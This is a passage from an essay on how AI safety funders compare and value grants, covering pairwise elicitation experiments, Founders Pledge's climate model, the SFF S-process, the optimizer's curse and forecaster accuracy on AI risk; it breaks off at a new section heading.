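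### Six researchers and fifteen works

A program can enforce the consistency rule, but the people who supply the ratios may not follow it. One of Gooen's readers guessed he might well value an apple and a banana at five cherries each and then say that an apple is worth two bananas.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tested how consistently informed people value research. He had hoped to combine their answers into a unit of research value that forecasters could use to predict the worth of new projects. He recruited six researchers he respected, including Gooen and Linch Zhang, who had priced a basis point of existential risk a few months earlier. Each spent one or two hours valuing 15 works, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

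An app showed each researcher two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. It chose the pairs with a sorting method that prevents circular rankings, so nobody could put A above B, B above C and C above A. But it didn't stop the sizes of the ratios from conflicting, and they did:

- Misha Yagudin valued one work at 2 times a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at 2 times a fourth. The first should therefore be worth 400 times the fourth. When he compared them directly, he said 33 times.
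- Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded. Even so, for one pair his direct answer was 10, while the chain of comparisons between the same two works gave 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000.

To get one value per work, Sempere assigned a reference paper on Goodhart's law a value of 1 and took the geometric mean of the values given by the different routes to it. If three routes put a work at 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, its value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. The geometric mean suits ratios because it treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as equal errors.

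The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed much more about how far apart their values were. Fin Moorhouse valued the top work at about 10^5 times the bottom one, while Leech's ratio was more than 10^12. The average ratio was between 10^7 and 10^8. One commenter thought it easy to justify a gap of 10^11 between a famous book and a wiki stub, since the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. These factors multiply to 10^11, but an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor.

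Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the test was quick and some participants weren't sure whether "value" meant a work's total benefit or only its counterfactual benefit. One said he had little intuition about the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply. Sempere thought more time would have made the answers more consistent, and proposed letting participants revise their own estimates before discussing them. But the result was bad enough that he gave up his plan for a unit based on the group's average.

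Sempere (2022) tried a second version with AI safety grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asking six researchers to value nine large grants. This time the researchers gave ranges, and they also valued the grants by a second method. For some researchers, the 90% intervals from the two methods didn't overlap for the same grant. Sempere suggests using such comparisons for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he recommends modelling how each grant is supposed to have its effect.

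*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) proposes a way to estimate values from conflicting answers. If each answer is the true ratio multiplied by a random error, taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, and an ordinary regression finds the values that fit them best. This reduces random error but can't correct a mistake that all the researchers share, such as overrating work by people they know.

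### When uncertainty cancels

We can compare grants that work through the same intermediate goal without knowing how much that goal is worth, much as we can compare $5 with $1 without knowing the value of a dollar, or two candidates for Congress without knowing the value of a seat. Suppose two fellowship programmes each cost $1 million and add *a* and *b* people to the field. If each person is worth *V*, the ratio of the programmes' values is *aV*/*bV*, or *a*/*b*, which doesn't depend on *V*.

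A formula shows how much this helps. Describe each uncertain factor by a spread *r*, the high end of its 90% range divided by the low end. If the factors are independent and lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the spread of their product is

*R* = exp(√(ln² *r*₁ + ln² *r*₂ + …))

Suppose *V* has a spread of 100, and *a* and *b* each have a spread of 3. The value of either fellowship has a spread of about 114, but the ratio between the two has a spread of only 4.7 because *V* cancels. If the second grant were instead a campaign with a separate, equally uncertain *V*, nothing would cancel. The ratio would have a spread of about 810, making the comparison more uncertain than the value of either grant alone.

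### Founders Pledge's climate grants

The climate team at Founders Pledge has built its grantmaking around this kind of cancellation. *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical grant as a chain of four uncertain steps. The paper assigns a 3-fold uncertainty to whether somebody else would have funded the work anyway. It assigns 10-fold or more to each of the other three, which are whether the work changes policy, how much the policy achieves at home, and whether the effects spread abroad. It multiplies these to get a total uncertainty of about 3,000-fold.

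A reader pointed out that this overstates the range, since four independent steps are unlikely to all turn out at the same extreme. The formula above gives about 63. Johannes Ackva accepted the correction and said he had only meant a quick demonstration. He added that a range of that order is still too wide to tell whether a grant meets a bar, and that realistic cases have seven or more uncertain steps.

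So the team compares grants with each other. Its worked example uses two fictional organisations. Organisation A campaigns for carbon removal in Europe, and organisation B supports advanced geothermal energy in the United States. The model scores them on seven attributes, including technology, region, the strength of the organisation and the chance that others would have paid. In each simulation, it draws a value for every factor and multiplies them. The team thinks advocacy is worth 5 to 20 times as much as direct work, but both organisations do advocacy, so that multiplier cancels out of the comparison.

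The differences come mostly from other factors. Geothermal was more cost-effective in over 90% of simulations. The team also expects it to do better in the futures with the worst climate damage, because carbon removal is expensive and would need a degree of international cooperation that such futures probably lack. On average, B scored 123 and A scored 3.7, a 33-fold difference, and B scored higher in 91% of simulations.

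The reader who corrected the 3,000-fold figure noted that expected value matters more than how often a grant comes out ahead, though B is ahead on both measures here. The example shows how the method works, but because the organisations are invented, it does not test whether using the method leads to better grants.

The method can also guide research. An earlier post by Founders Pledge describes a tool that simulates thousands of ways the world might be, ranks whole portfolios of grants and identifies which uncertainties could change the ranking. In one demonstration, the choice between two portfolios depended about ten times as much on the value of work that introduces new ideas into public debate as on the prospects of particular technologies, so the team would study the value of that work first.

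Founders Pledge's *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026) invites organisations in other cause areas to use the tool. In AI safety, it would help most with comparing similar grants. For example, two teams working on deception detectors both depend on whether developers would use a detector, so this uncertainty would cancel out. Between a research team and an audit campaign, the value of preventing AI takeover would cancel out. But the comparison would still depend on whether a detector will work on future models, which matters only to the research team, and on whether a law will change what companies do, which matters mainly to the campaign. Those are probably among the largest uncertainties.

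### A ranking without a bar

A funder can rank two fellowships without knowing how much an additional person in the field is worth, but needs that value to decide whether to fund either one. Suppose each fellowship costs $1 million, and the first adds ten people while the second adds five. The first is twice as good whatever a person is worth. Now suppose the funder's bar is 3 units per $1 million. If each additional person is worth 2 units, the programmes score 20 and 10, and the funder should support both. If a person is worth 0.2 units, they score 2 and 1, and the funder should turn both down.

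If *V* is negative, the ranking reverses. Someone who thinks new recruits mostly help AI companies build more dangerous systems should prefer the programme that adds five people, but would rather fund neither.

The funder could add a benchmark to the table, such as the last grant it approved. If that grant was for another fellowship, the comparison stays precise, but the funder has to assume that the earlier fellowship was worth funding. If it was a donation to a malaria charity, the comparison tests whether the new fellowship is worth funding, but the result is again uncertain because the two grants have so little in common.

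Founders Pledge's climate team takes the donor's interest in climate as given and looks for the best use of that money. It can fund grants in order of rank until the budget runs out, so it has little need to know how much good each one does in absolute terms. A funder that could also buy malaria nets, or keep the money for next year, has to know how much good its top-ranked grant would do.

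## Deciding by judgement, with estimates as one input

Stein-Perlman decides on grants by calculation. Other AI safety funders make some estimates of how much good a grant would do, but they also consider the applicant's record, the opinions of people they trust, and their own sense of whether the plan will work.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, defended this practice in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). He explained why GiveWell rated charities on several criteria instead of converting everything into one metric, even though it aims to do as much good as possible per dollar.

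### Two ways to use the same numbers

In sequence thinking, the funder relies on a single model, breaking a decision into parts, making a best guess about each one, and accepting the conclusion that follows from the guesses together. A funder who lets a BOTEC decide a grant is using sequence thinking. In cluster thinking, the funder considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what each one implies, and gives more weight to the more robust perspectives. Karnofsky uses "robust" to mean, roughly, that a perspective would probably survive more information and more thought.

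He compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then discounts the estimates. In his example, the sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. They cut the space estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because vaccine charities have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which could easily happen if the estimate counts everyone who might one day live in space.

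A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The space calculation weakly supports the space charity, but the more robust considerations all favour vaccines. A larger guess about the number of future people wouldn't change this, because Karnofsky limits the weight of an uncertain argument whatever its conclusion. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty, he gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10.

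### Why limit a large number

Karnofsky's simplest reason is that one bad input can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson made a case for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, that depends on ten propositions, each with an estimated probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of one of them is 1 in 100,000, the product is at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a condition has the same effect, because including it would have lowered the estimate. These errors therefore tend to make a plan look better than it is.

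Discounting the result doesn't fully solve the problem, because the funder has to guess the discount too. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that they should jump from a height. They should distrust the plan however large the benefit seems, and they shouldn't rely on their own estimate of how much to adjust for being drunk. A grantmaker is less impaired, but a guess about the value of the whole future is much harder to check than the height of a jump.

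He also expects most of a donation's effects to come through routes that nobody has listed. A calculation covers only the listed routes, while expert opinion and the record of similar projects may provide some evidence about the rest. Someone who has watched a hundred bills fail might distrust the hypothetical audit campaign without being able to say which step will go wrong. That distrust is evidence, but it has no obvious place in the formula.

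Karnofsky acknowledges that the cap can give as much weight to one charity seeming better run as to another having a goal 200 billion times as important. He says he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he took them for naive chains of logic and underestimated the work behind them. A funder that applied the cap strictly could have made no AI safety grants while the field was an eccentric concern.

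Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which he prefers for finding new ideas, exposing them to criticism and understanding a subject deeply, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice. He advises anyone who thinks an argument deserves more weight than he gives it to make its inputs more certain, because showing that it contains no obvious mistake isn't enough.

### Quick decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund

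The Long-Term Future Fund supports people and projects that aim to improve the long-run future, many of them in AI safety. Its managers score applications and vote on them. In 2023 one manager guessed that they made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) for 5–20% of grants. Another had made BOTECs for whole classes of grants, such as independent researchers and websites, and then mostly used rough heuristics for individual applications.

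A third manager more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If the new grant cost two and a half times as much, the manager would ask whether two grants like it would be better than five breakeven grants. The manager could answer without a formula, but was still using the breakeven grant as a unit of value.

The managers work part-time and don't spend long on most applications. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by someone who joined the fund as a guest manager in 2022, justifies this by arguing that good applications will get money anyway and bad ones won't, so investigation matters only for those near the bar. Most of those are near the bar because they would do a modest amount of good, and a funder loses little by misjudging them.

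Suppose a $50,000 application is equally likely to be 10% better or 10% worse than a breakeven grant. Finding out which would be worth only as much as $2,500 of spending on breakeven grants. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to do six times as much good as a breakeven grant or four times as much harm. The average is the same, but finding out would be worth $125,000. The manager would investigate the second application if there were a realistic way to learn the answer, but often there isn't one.

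This argument for quick judgement still relies on a rough estimate, because the manager has to recognise which applications could do great harm. Quick judgement also leaves most of the decision to impressions of the applicants. The guest manager thought most rejections of projects that the fund seriously considered came from doubts about whether the applicant suited the work.

Longview Philanthropy advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It says it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. It looks for the best use of the next dollar across technical research, field-building and policy, and also starts projects through calls for proposals. It hasn't said how much the estimates count in its final decisions.

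### A bar from a ranking

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, and AI safety lost one of its main funders. Open Philanthropy then ranked its past longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future, to help set a new minimum standard for funding.

A funder can set a bar for new grants by ranking its past ones, without a common unit of cost-effectiveness. Suppose its past grants, ranked from best to worst per dollar, cost $5 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million, and it expects to have $30 million for the next period. It could afford the first three again, so a new grant should be at least as good per dollar as the third. The funder can make that comparison without knowing how much good the third grant did.

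This works if future applications resemble past ones and the budget is already fixed. Open Philanthropy once expected to rely on many deep judgement calls to set its budgets for broad areas of giving. It considered having staff fill in their own values for the main inputs, discuss their differences and report the medians. The foundation's funders would still make the final decision.

### The S-process

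The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, combines personal judgement with a good deal of arithmetic. It calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. In 2025 it used twelve evaluators, known as recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The process works roughly like this:

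1. Each recommender gives each applicant a marginal value curve, which shows how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. In 2021 recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve between those points.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
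4. An algorithm spends each recommender's share on whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. In 2021 the recommenders' simulated selves took turns to spend $1,000 at a time.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to direct. She values the research team's first dollar at 10 and thinks the team can use up to $400,000. She values the fellowship's first dollar at 6 and thinks it can use up to $600,000. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at those limits, and nobody else funds either applicant, the team gets $200,000 and the fellowship gets $100,000. At that point, another dollar to either applicant is worth 5 to her.

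Her 5, 6 and 10 are amounts in a common unit, but only she uses that unit. If she multiplied all her numbers by a thousand, the money would go to the same places. Another recommender's 10 might mean something different, so the algorithm can't be used to compare their enthusiasm. Tallinn's curves handle this by setting how much money each recommender controls.

The fund also averages everyone's curves into a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", weighted so that each person has equal influence. Without the weights, the person who wrote the biggest numbers would dominate the average. In 2025, the Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had three each. The source of support varied a lot among three of that year's recommendations.

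| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

The three people on the Freedom Track accounted for 97% of the funding recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the synthetic mean accounted for none of it. Most of FAR AI's funding came from the mean. A committee that funded only what most of its members agreed on might have treated the two organizations very differently.

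The round totaled $34.33 million, well above the planned $10 million to $20 million. About 86% went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorted the 89 recipients by cause area based on their websites.

Because the curves exist in writing, the fund could reuse them to advise other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. The biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 from the first $5 million and $170,000 from the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 and then $990,000. A funder couldn't calculate these amounts from a list of approvals and rejections alone.

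The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement have separate rounds, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders, so no recommender has to compare the value of animal welfare grants with that of AI safety grants.

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was one of six recommenders in 2021, when the fund allocated $9.6 million. He praised his colleagues' effort and honesty but found several problems with the process.

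Mowshowitz thought a recommender who took the numbers seriously would often value one applicant tens or hundreds of times as highly as another. In practice nobody entered values that far apart. He put this down mostly to hedging or a wish to seem reasonable, and said the entries meant little beyond their order. But the algorithm treats them as real quantities. If the recommender in the example above privately thinks the research team's first dollar is worth 600 but enters 10, a third of the $300,000 goes to the fellowship. Had she entered her true values, the team would have received all of it. She has limited the influence of one extreme judgement, much as Karnofsky recommends, without saying so.

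Mowshowitz also worried that the process could fund harmful projects, because recommenders could not enter negative values. A project got money if one recommender liked it enough, even if the other five thought it was dangerous. He suggested allowing negative numbers and making them highly visible to the group. He also wanted to fund the applicants that most recommenders supported before dividing the rest of the money, so that nobody would be tempted to leave a shared favourite for someone else to fund.

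His other main complaint was lack of time. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after very little research, and old impressions of people and organisations strongly influenced decisions. He wanted paid assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began.

Some of this is out of date. In 2021 the recommenders had more money than good options, so they mostly asked whether an applicant was good enough. Mowshowitz reports in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that there were more than twice as many applications and that they were consistently better. When there isn't enough money for every good applicant, recommenders have to compare good applicants with each other, so the sizes of the numbers matter more.

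A more recent recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders, but thinks the grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. This is mild criticism of the decisions, since even a twofold loss would be small compared with the disagreements over conversion rates in the long calculations.

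### Manifund's week as GiveWell

Manifund, which Chen founded, hosts charitable projects that are looking for donors. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes how one of its writers spent about 20 hours finding out whether Manifund could publish evaluations of AI safety organisations as rigorous as GiveWell's evaluations of health charities.

The writer planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of giving another dollar to each nonprofit. There were more than 50, too many to evaluate at once, so the writer sorted them by how they hoped to reduce risk. Some try to stop developers from releasing unsafe models, for example through audits and standards, while others try to make the models safer. The writer chose the second group and narrowed it to 13 organisations whose work might apply to AI far more capable than people, six of which were publicly asking for donations.

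The project stopped there and produced no cost-effectiveness estimate or ranking of the six. The writer was unsure how to rank them and concluded that Manifund lacked the resources to evaluate every organisation by hand. The writer proposed ways to collect other people's judgements on the platform, such as anonymous expert comments and one-click reactions like "Right idea, wrong team". Applicants could also explain why they hadn't found money elsewhere.

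That last proposal addresses a common worry among small donors that the big funders have already examined and rejected any project still looking for money. The writer wanted those funders to publish more of their reasoning, since donors can't otherwise tell whether a funder considered and rejected a project or never received an application. Lack of support from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wasn't always a bad sign, since Manifund had given the research group Timaeus a start-up grant several months before Open Philanthropy funded it.

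Twenty hours is far too short to show that a GiveWell for AI safety is impossible, and the writer expected to reach quite different views after 100 hours. The trial does give some idea of how much time the work would take, because the writer spent all twenty hours without estimating what even one organisation achieves.

### The exchange rates nobody wrote down

A funder that decides by judgement still trades one kind of good for another. Suppose the hypothetical funder approves the $1 million fellowship, which adds five people to the field, and rejects the $1 million campaign, which adds 4 percentage points to the chance of an audit law. This choice implies that the funder values the five people more than the 4 points. The next year, it rejects a $1 million fellowship that would add ten people and approves a $1 million campaign that would add 3 points.

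Over the two years, the funder bought five people and 3 points for $2 million. With the opposite decisions, it would have bought ten people and 4 points for the same money. Each decision might have seemed sensible at the time, and something might have changed in between to justify the switch. But if the funder never wrote down what it thought a person or a point was worth, nobody is likely to notice that the switch needs justifying.

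Rethink Priorities raises a related problem with dividing money among causes before choosing projects. A funder can overlook an unusually good or bad project because of its overall view of the cause. The division also goes out of date as the best projects get funded, and a funder that never compares specific projects across causes may be slow to notice.

Karnofsky would accept much of this, since he values explicit models for exposing assumptions, but he objects to basing decisions on their results alone. A funder could write down its implied rates, look for contradictions like the one above, and still decide each grant by weighing several considerations. That would catch the worst inconsistencies without making the whole budget depend on one guess about the value of a law.

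### Gaming the numbers, and gaming the people

Applicants who know which numbers matter have a reason to improve them. Mowshowitz advised anyone who wanted money from the S-process to ask for a lot of it and make a credible case that they could spend it. In the earlier example, if the research team persuades the recommender that it could use $800,000 instead of $400,000, its curve falls half as fast. The team then gets the whole $300,000 and the fellowship gets nothing, though the recommender still values the team's first dollar at 10.

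Applicants can also exaggerate their results. In the 2021 round, one organisation received less money because a recommender thought its claimed impact rested on an invalid calculation, which it hadn't corrected when told. Mowshowitz mostly overlooked this, partly because he thought the funding system put organisations under heavy pressure to make such claims, and partly because he still found plenty of impact when he did his own calculation.

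Grantmakers can mislead themselves even when applicants are honest. Karnofsky notes that when the most important inputs are guesses, people often seem able to reach any conclusion they like. A precise score can then make an intuition look like a finding. Zhang had a similar worry about his prices for a basis point.

But applicants can game judgement too. Mowshowitz also advised them to get to know insiders, fit into familiar categories of work, and avoid anything that might make a recommender uncomfortable. These tactics can work even when funders don't use a formula, and getting to know insiders is hardest for people outside the field's social circle. With an inflated budget, another recommender can at least question the number.

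A funder can reduce the first kind of gaming by setting its own conversion rates before it reads the applications, so that applicants supply facts about their projects but don't set the value of a trained researcher or a new law. If the funder publishes the rates, other donors can check them, but applicants can also tailor their proposals to them. Publishing the rates after the round closes would delay the tailoring by a year.

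## Whether the numbers can be estimated well enough

Even funders who calculate everything agree that most inputs to a back-of-the-envelope calculation are guesses. Whether the results are still useful depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between grants. Estimates that could be wrong by a factor of five can distinguish two grants that differ a hundredfold, but not two that differ by 50%.

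### How errors combine

Suppose a BOTEC multiplies four guesses, each with a 50% interval of 1.3 times either way. The funder thinks there is an even chance that the right number lies between the guess divided by 1.3 and the guess multiplied by 1.3. If the errors are independent and lognormal, some of them will partly cancel. When *n* factors all have the same interval, *q* times either way, the formula used earlier to compare fellowships simplifies to

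*q*^√*n*

Here that is 1.3^√4, or a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. If all four guesses were off by a factor of 1.3 in the same direction, the combined error would be 1.3⁴, or a factor of about 2.9.

Comparing two such grants takes eight guesses, so the 50% interval for the ratio between them extends by a factor of 1.3^√8, or 2.1, either way. If one grant looks 2.1 times as good as the other, the bottom of that interval is a ratio of 1, where the two are equally good. A quarter of the probability lies below that point, so there is a 75% chance that the grant that looks better really is better.

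Stein-Perlman uses these numbers to illustrate the method, but 1.3 is optimistic for many inputs. The independent reviewer of Neyman's election model gave a 50% interval for the price of a vote that spanned a factor of ten, or a factor of about 3.2 either way. The table shows the effect of greater uncertainty in all four factors.

| Interval for each factor | Interval for the product | Lead needed for 75% confidence | Lead needed for 90% confidence | Chance that a tenfold lead is real |
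|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times either way | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 2 times either way | 4 | 7.1 | 41 | 79% |
| 3 times either way | 9 | 22 | 370 | 69% |

With factors of 3, a grant has to look about 22 times as good as another before the funder can be 75% confident that it is better.

Stein-Perlman treats the "right number" as the estimate the funder would reach after thinking about the input for a long time, not as the outcome. If a campaign gets $1 million and its candidate still loses, 6 percentage points may have been the right estimate of the money's effect. The interval covers only the mistakes that more thought would correct, so it is narrower than the funder's uncertainty about what will happen.

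The formula also assumes that the errors in its inputs are independent, but enthusiasm for a project can affect every input. Someone who overestimates an audit law's chance of passing may also overestimate its effect and underestimate how many other donors would pay for it. If four inputs are each three times too high, the score is 81 times too high.

### Mean or median

A range has more than one possible summary. The median has equal chances of being too high and too low, while the mean is the expected value. For a lognormal quantity the mean is higher, because the range stretches much further above the median than below it. The ratio is

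mean / median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln *q* / 0.674

If the product's interval extends a factor of 1.7 either way, the mean is about 1.35 times the median, and a funder could ignore the difference. If it extends a factor of 9 either way, the mean is about 200 times the median.

Suppose a research grant has a median score of 20x with an interval of 1.7, and a campaign has a median of 1x with an interval of 9. The campaign has the higher mean, about 200x compared with 27x, even though it would turn out better than the research grant less than one time in five.

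A funder who wants to maximize expected value should use the mean. But the best 1% of cases account for more than 80% of the campaign's mean, and the funder knows least about those cases. The mean is also very sensitive to the assumed spread. Widening each factor's interval from 3 times either way to 3.5 times raises the mean from 200 times the median to almost 1,000 times.

Some of this is an artefact of assuming a lognormal distribution. If each factor's interval runs from a third of its median to 3 times its median, its mean is 3.8 times its median. A chance of success with a median of 30% would then have a mean of 113%, which is impossible. A funder should therefore limit each range to values that could be true before averaging. That helps with probabilities, but the value of a law or a seat in Congress has no obvious upper limit.

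### Why the highest score is probably too high

A funder who picks the highest-scoring of many grants tends to pick one whose score has a large upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

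The problem grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose a funder scores ten grants that are all actually worth 1x. The highest score will typically be 3x if each score has an interval of a factor of 1.7 either way, and 150x if the interval is a factor of 9 either way.

Real grants aren't all equally good, which reduces disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results but still found less disappointment when the true values of the options were further apart. The option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one.

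The usual treatment is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have believed about the grant before doing the calculation. The statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler and another article a year later both used a version of this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected score is a weighted average:

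corrected score = prior^(1 − *w*) × estimate^*w*

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose a campaign scores 75x, as the Bores campaign did in Stein-Perlman's illustration, and the funder's prior is centred on 1x. If true values vary as much as the errors do, *w* is one half, and the corrected score is √75, or about 9x. The result depends heavily on that comparison:

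- If true values typically vary by 3 times either way and the errors by 9, *w* is one fifth and the 75x shrinks to 2.4x.
- If true values vary by 9 times either way and the errors by 3, *w* is four fifths and it shrinks only to 32x.

These corrected scores are medians, so the expected values are somewhat higher.

The correction can change the order of grants when one estimate is much less certain than another, but not when the grants share a prior and have equally large errors. For example, a research grant estimated at 5x, with errors half as wide as the spread of true values, is corrected to 3.6x, which is higher than the campaign's 2.4x.

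The centre of the prior matters too. A funder who thinks political grants are typically worth 10x would shrink the campaign's score to about 27x instead of 9x. The prior for a kind of grant can therefore affect the decision as much as the calculation does, and the funder usually has to guess that prior.

Stein-Perlman warns new grantmakers about a related effect in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*. If other funders could have supported a project, a grantmaker makes a difference only when all of them declined, and they may have known of a problem that the grantmaker missed. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 2x or 0.5x, and any other funder would approve it 80% of the time if it is worth 2x and 30% of the time if it is worth 0.5x. If two funders independently decline it, the chance that it is worth 2x falls from 50% to about 8%, and its expected score falls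 from 1.25x to about 0.6x. Stein-Perlman suggests asking the other funders why they declined, though they can't always share their reasons.

### What experts and forecasters disagree about

Many BOTECs for AI safety grants depend on the probability of catastrophe. The largest attempt to estimate it reliably was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, experts in fields related to existential risk and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through several stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

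According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of discussion did not bring the two groups' estimates together, though the organisers had hoped it would.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' figures would change a grant's cost per basis point about eightfold. Suppose a $300 million programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk from AI. That is a reduction of 3 basis points on the experts' figure, at $100 million per basis point, or 0.38 on the superforecasters', at about $790 million per basis point. Zhang was comfortable with the lower price in 2021, but the higher one is well above what he would pay even for an urgent grant.

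*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study by the institute, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. Because of how the participants were chosen, this gap doesn't show how far apart two informed people typically are, but a funder could easily take advice from someone in either group.

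### What their track records can settle

A funder might try to choose between these groups by checking whose forecasts have been more accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. AI systems did better than most participants expected on three academic benchmarks and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

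This makes the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk look less credible, because the speed of AI progress surprised them more. But faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will cause extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Participants' short-run accuracy also barely correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. The funder therefore can't use these records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

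The individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. A funder can do the same with little extra effort by asking several people to estimate each input.

More recent forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds. One reader pointed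 out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had already solved three between them.

In spring 2026, the panel made a similar forecast about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

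Not every group has underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast several results a year ahead. They were mostly early in their careers, expected advanced AI soon and thought it might be very dangerous.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on advanced mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
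| Score on fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2 |
| Score on cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16B | $30.4B | 1.9 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

The benchmark errors are between 1.02 and 1.3 times, in line with the optimistic row of the combined-error table, partly because a percentage score can't go above 100. The errors about revenue and public opinion are between 1.9 and 3.2 times, closer to the pessimistic rows. A grantmaker's guesses about whether legislators will pass a law, or whether companies will change their behaviour because of it, are more like forecasts of revenue and public opinion than forecasts of a test score. They are also usually about events more than one year away.

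There is little evidence about forecasts over much longer periods. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, because they were often too vague to judge and it could be hard to find out what had happened.

### Calibration for very small probabilities

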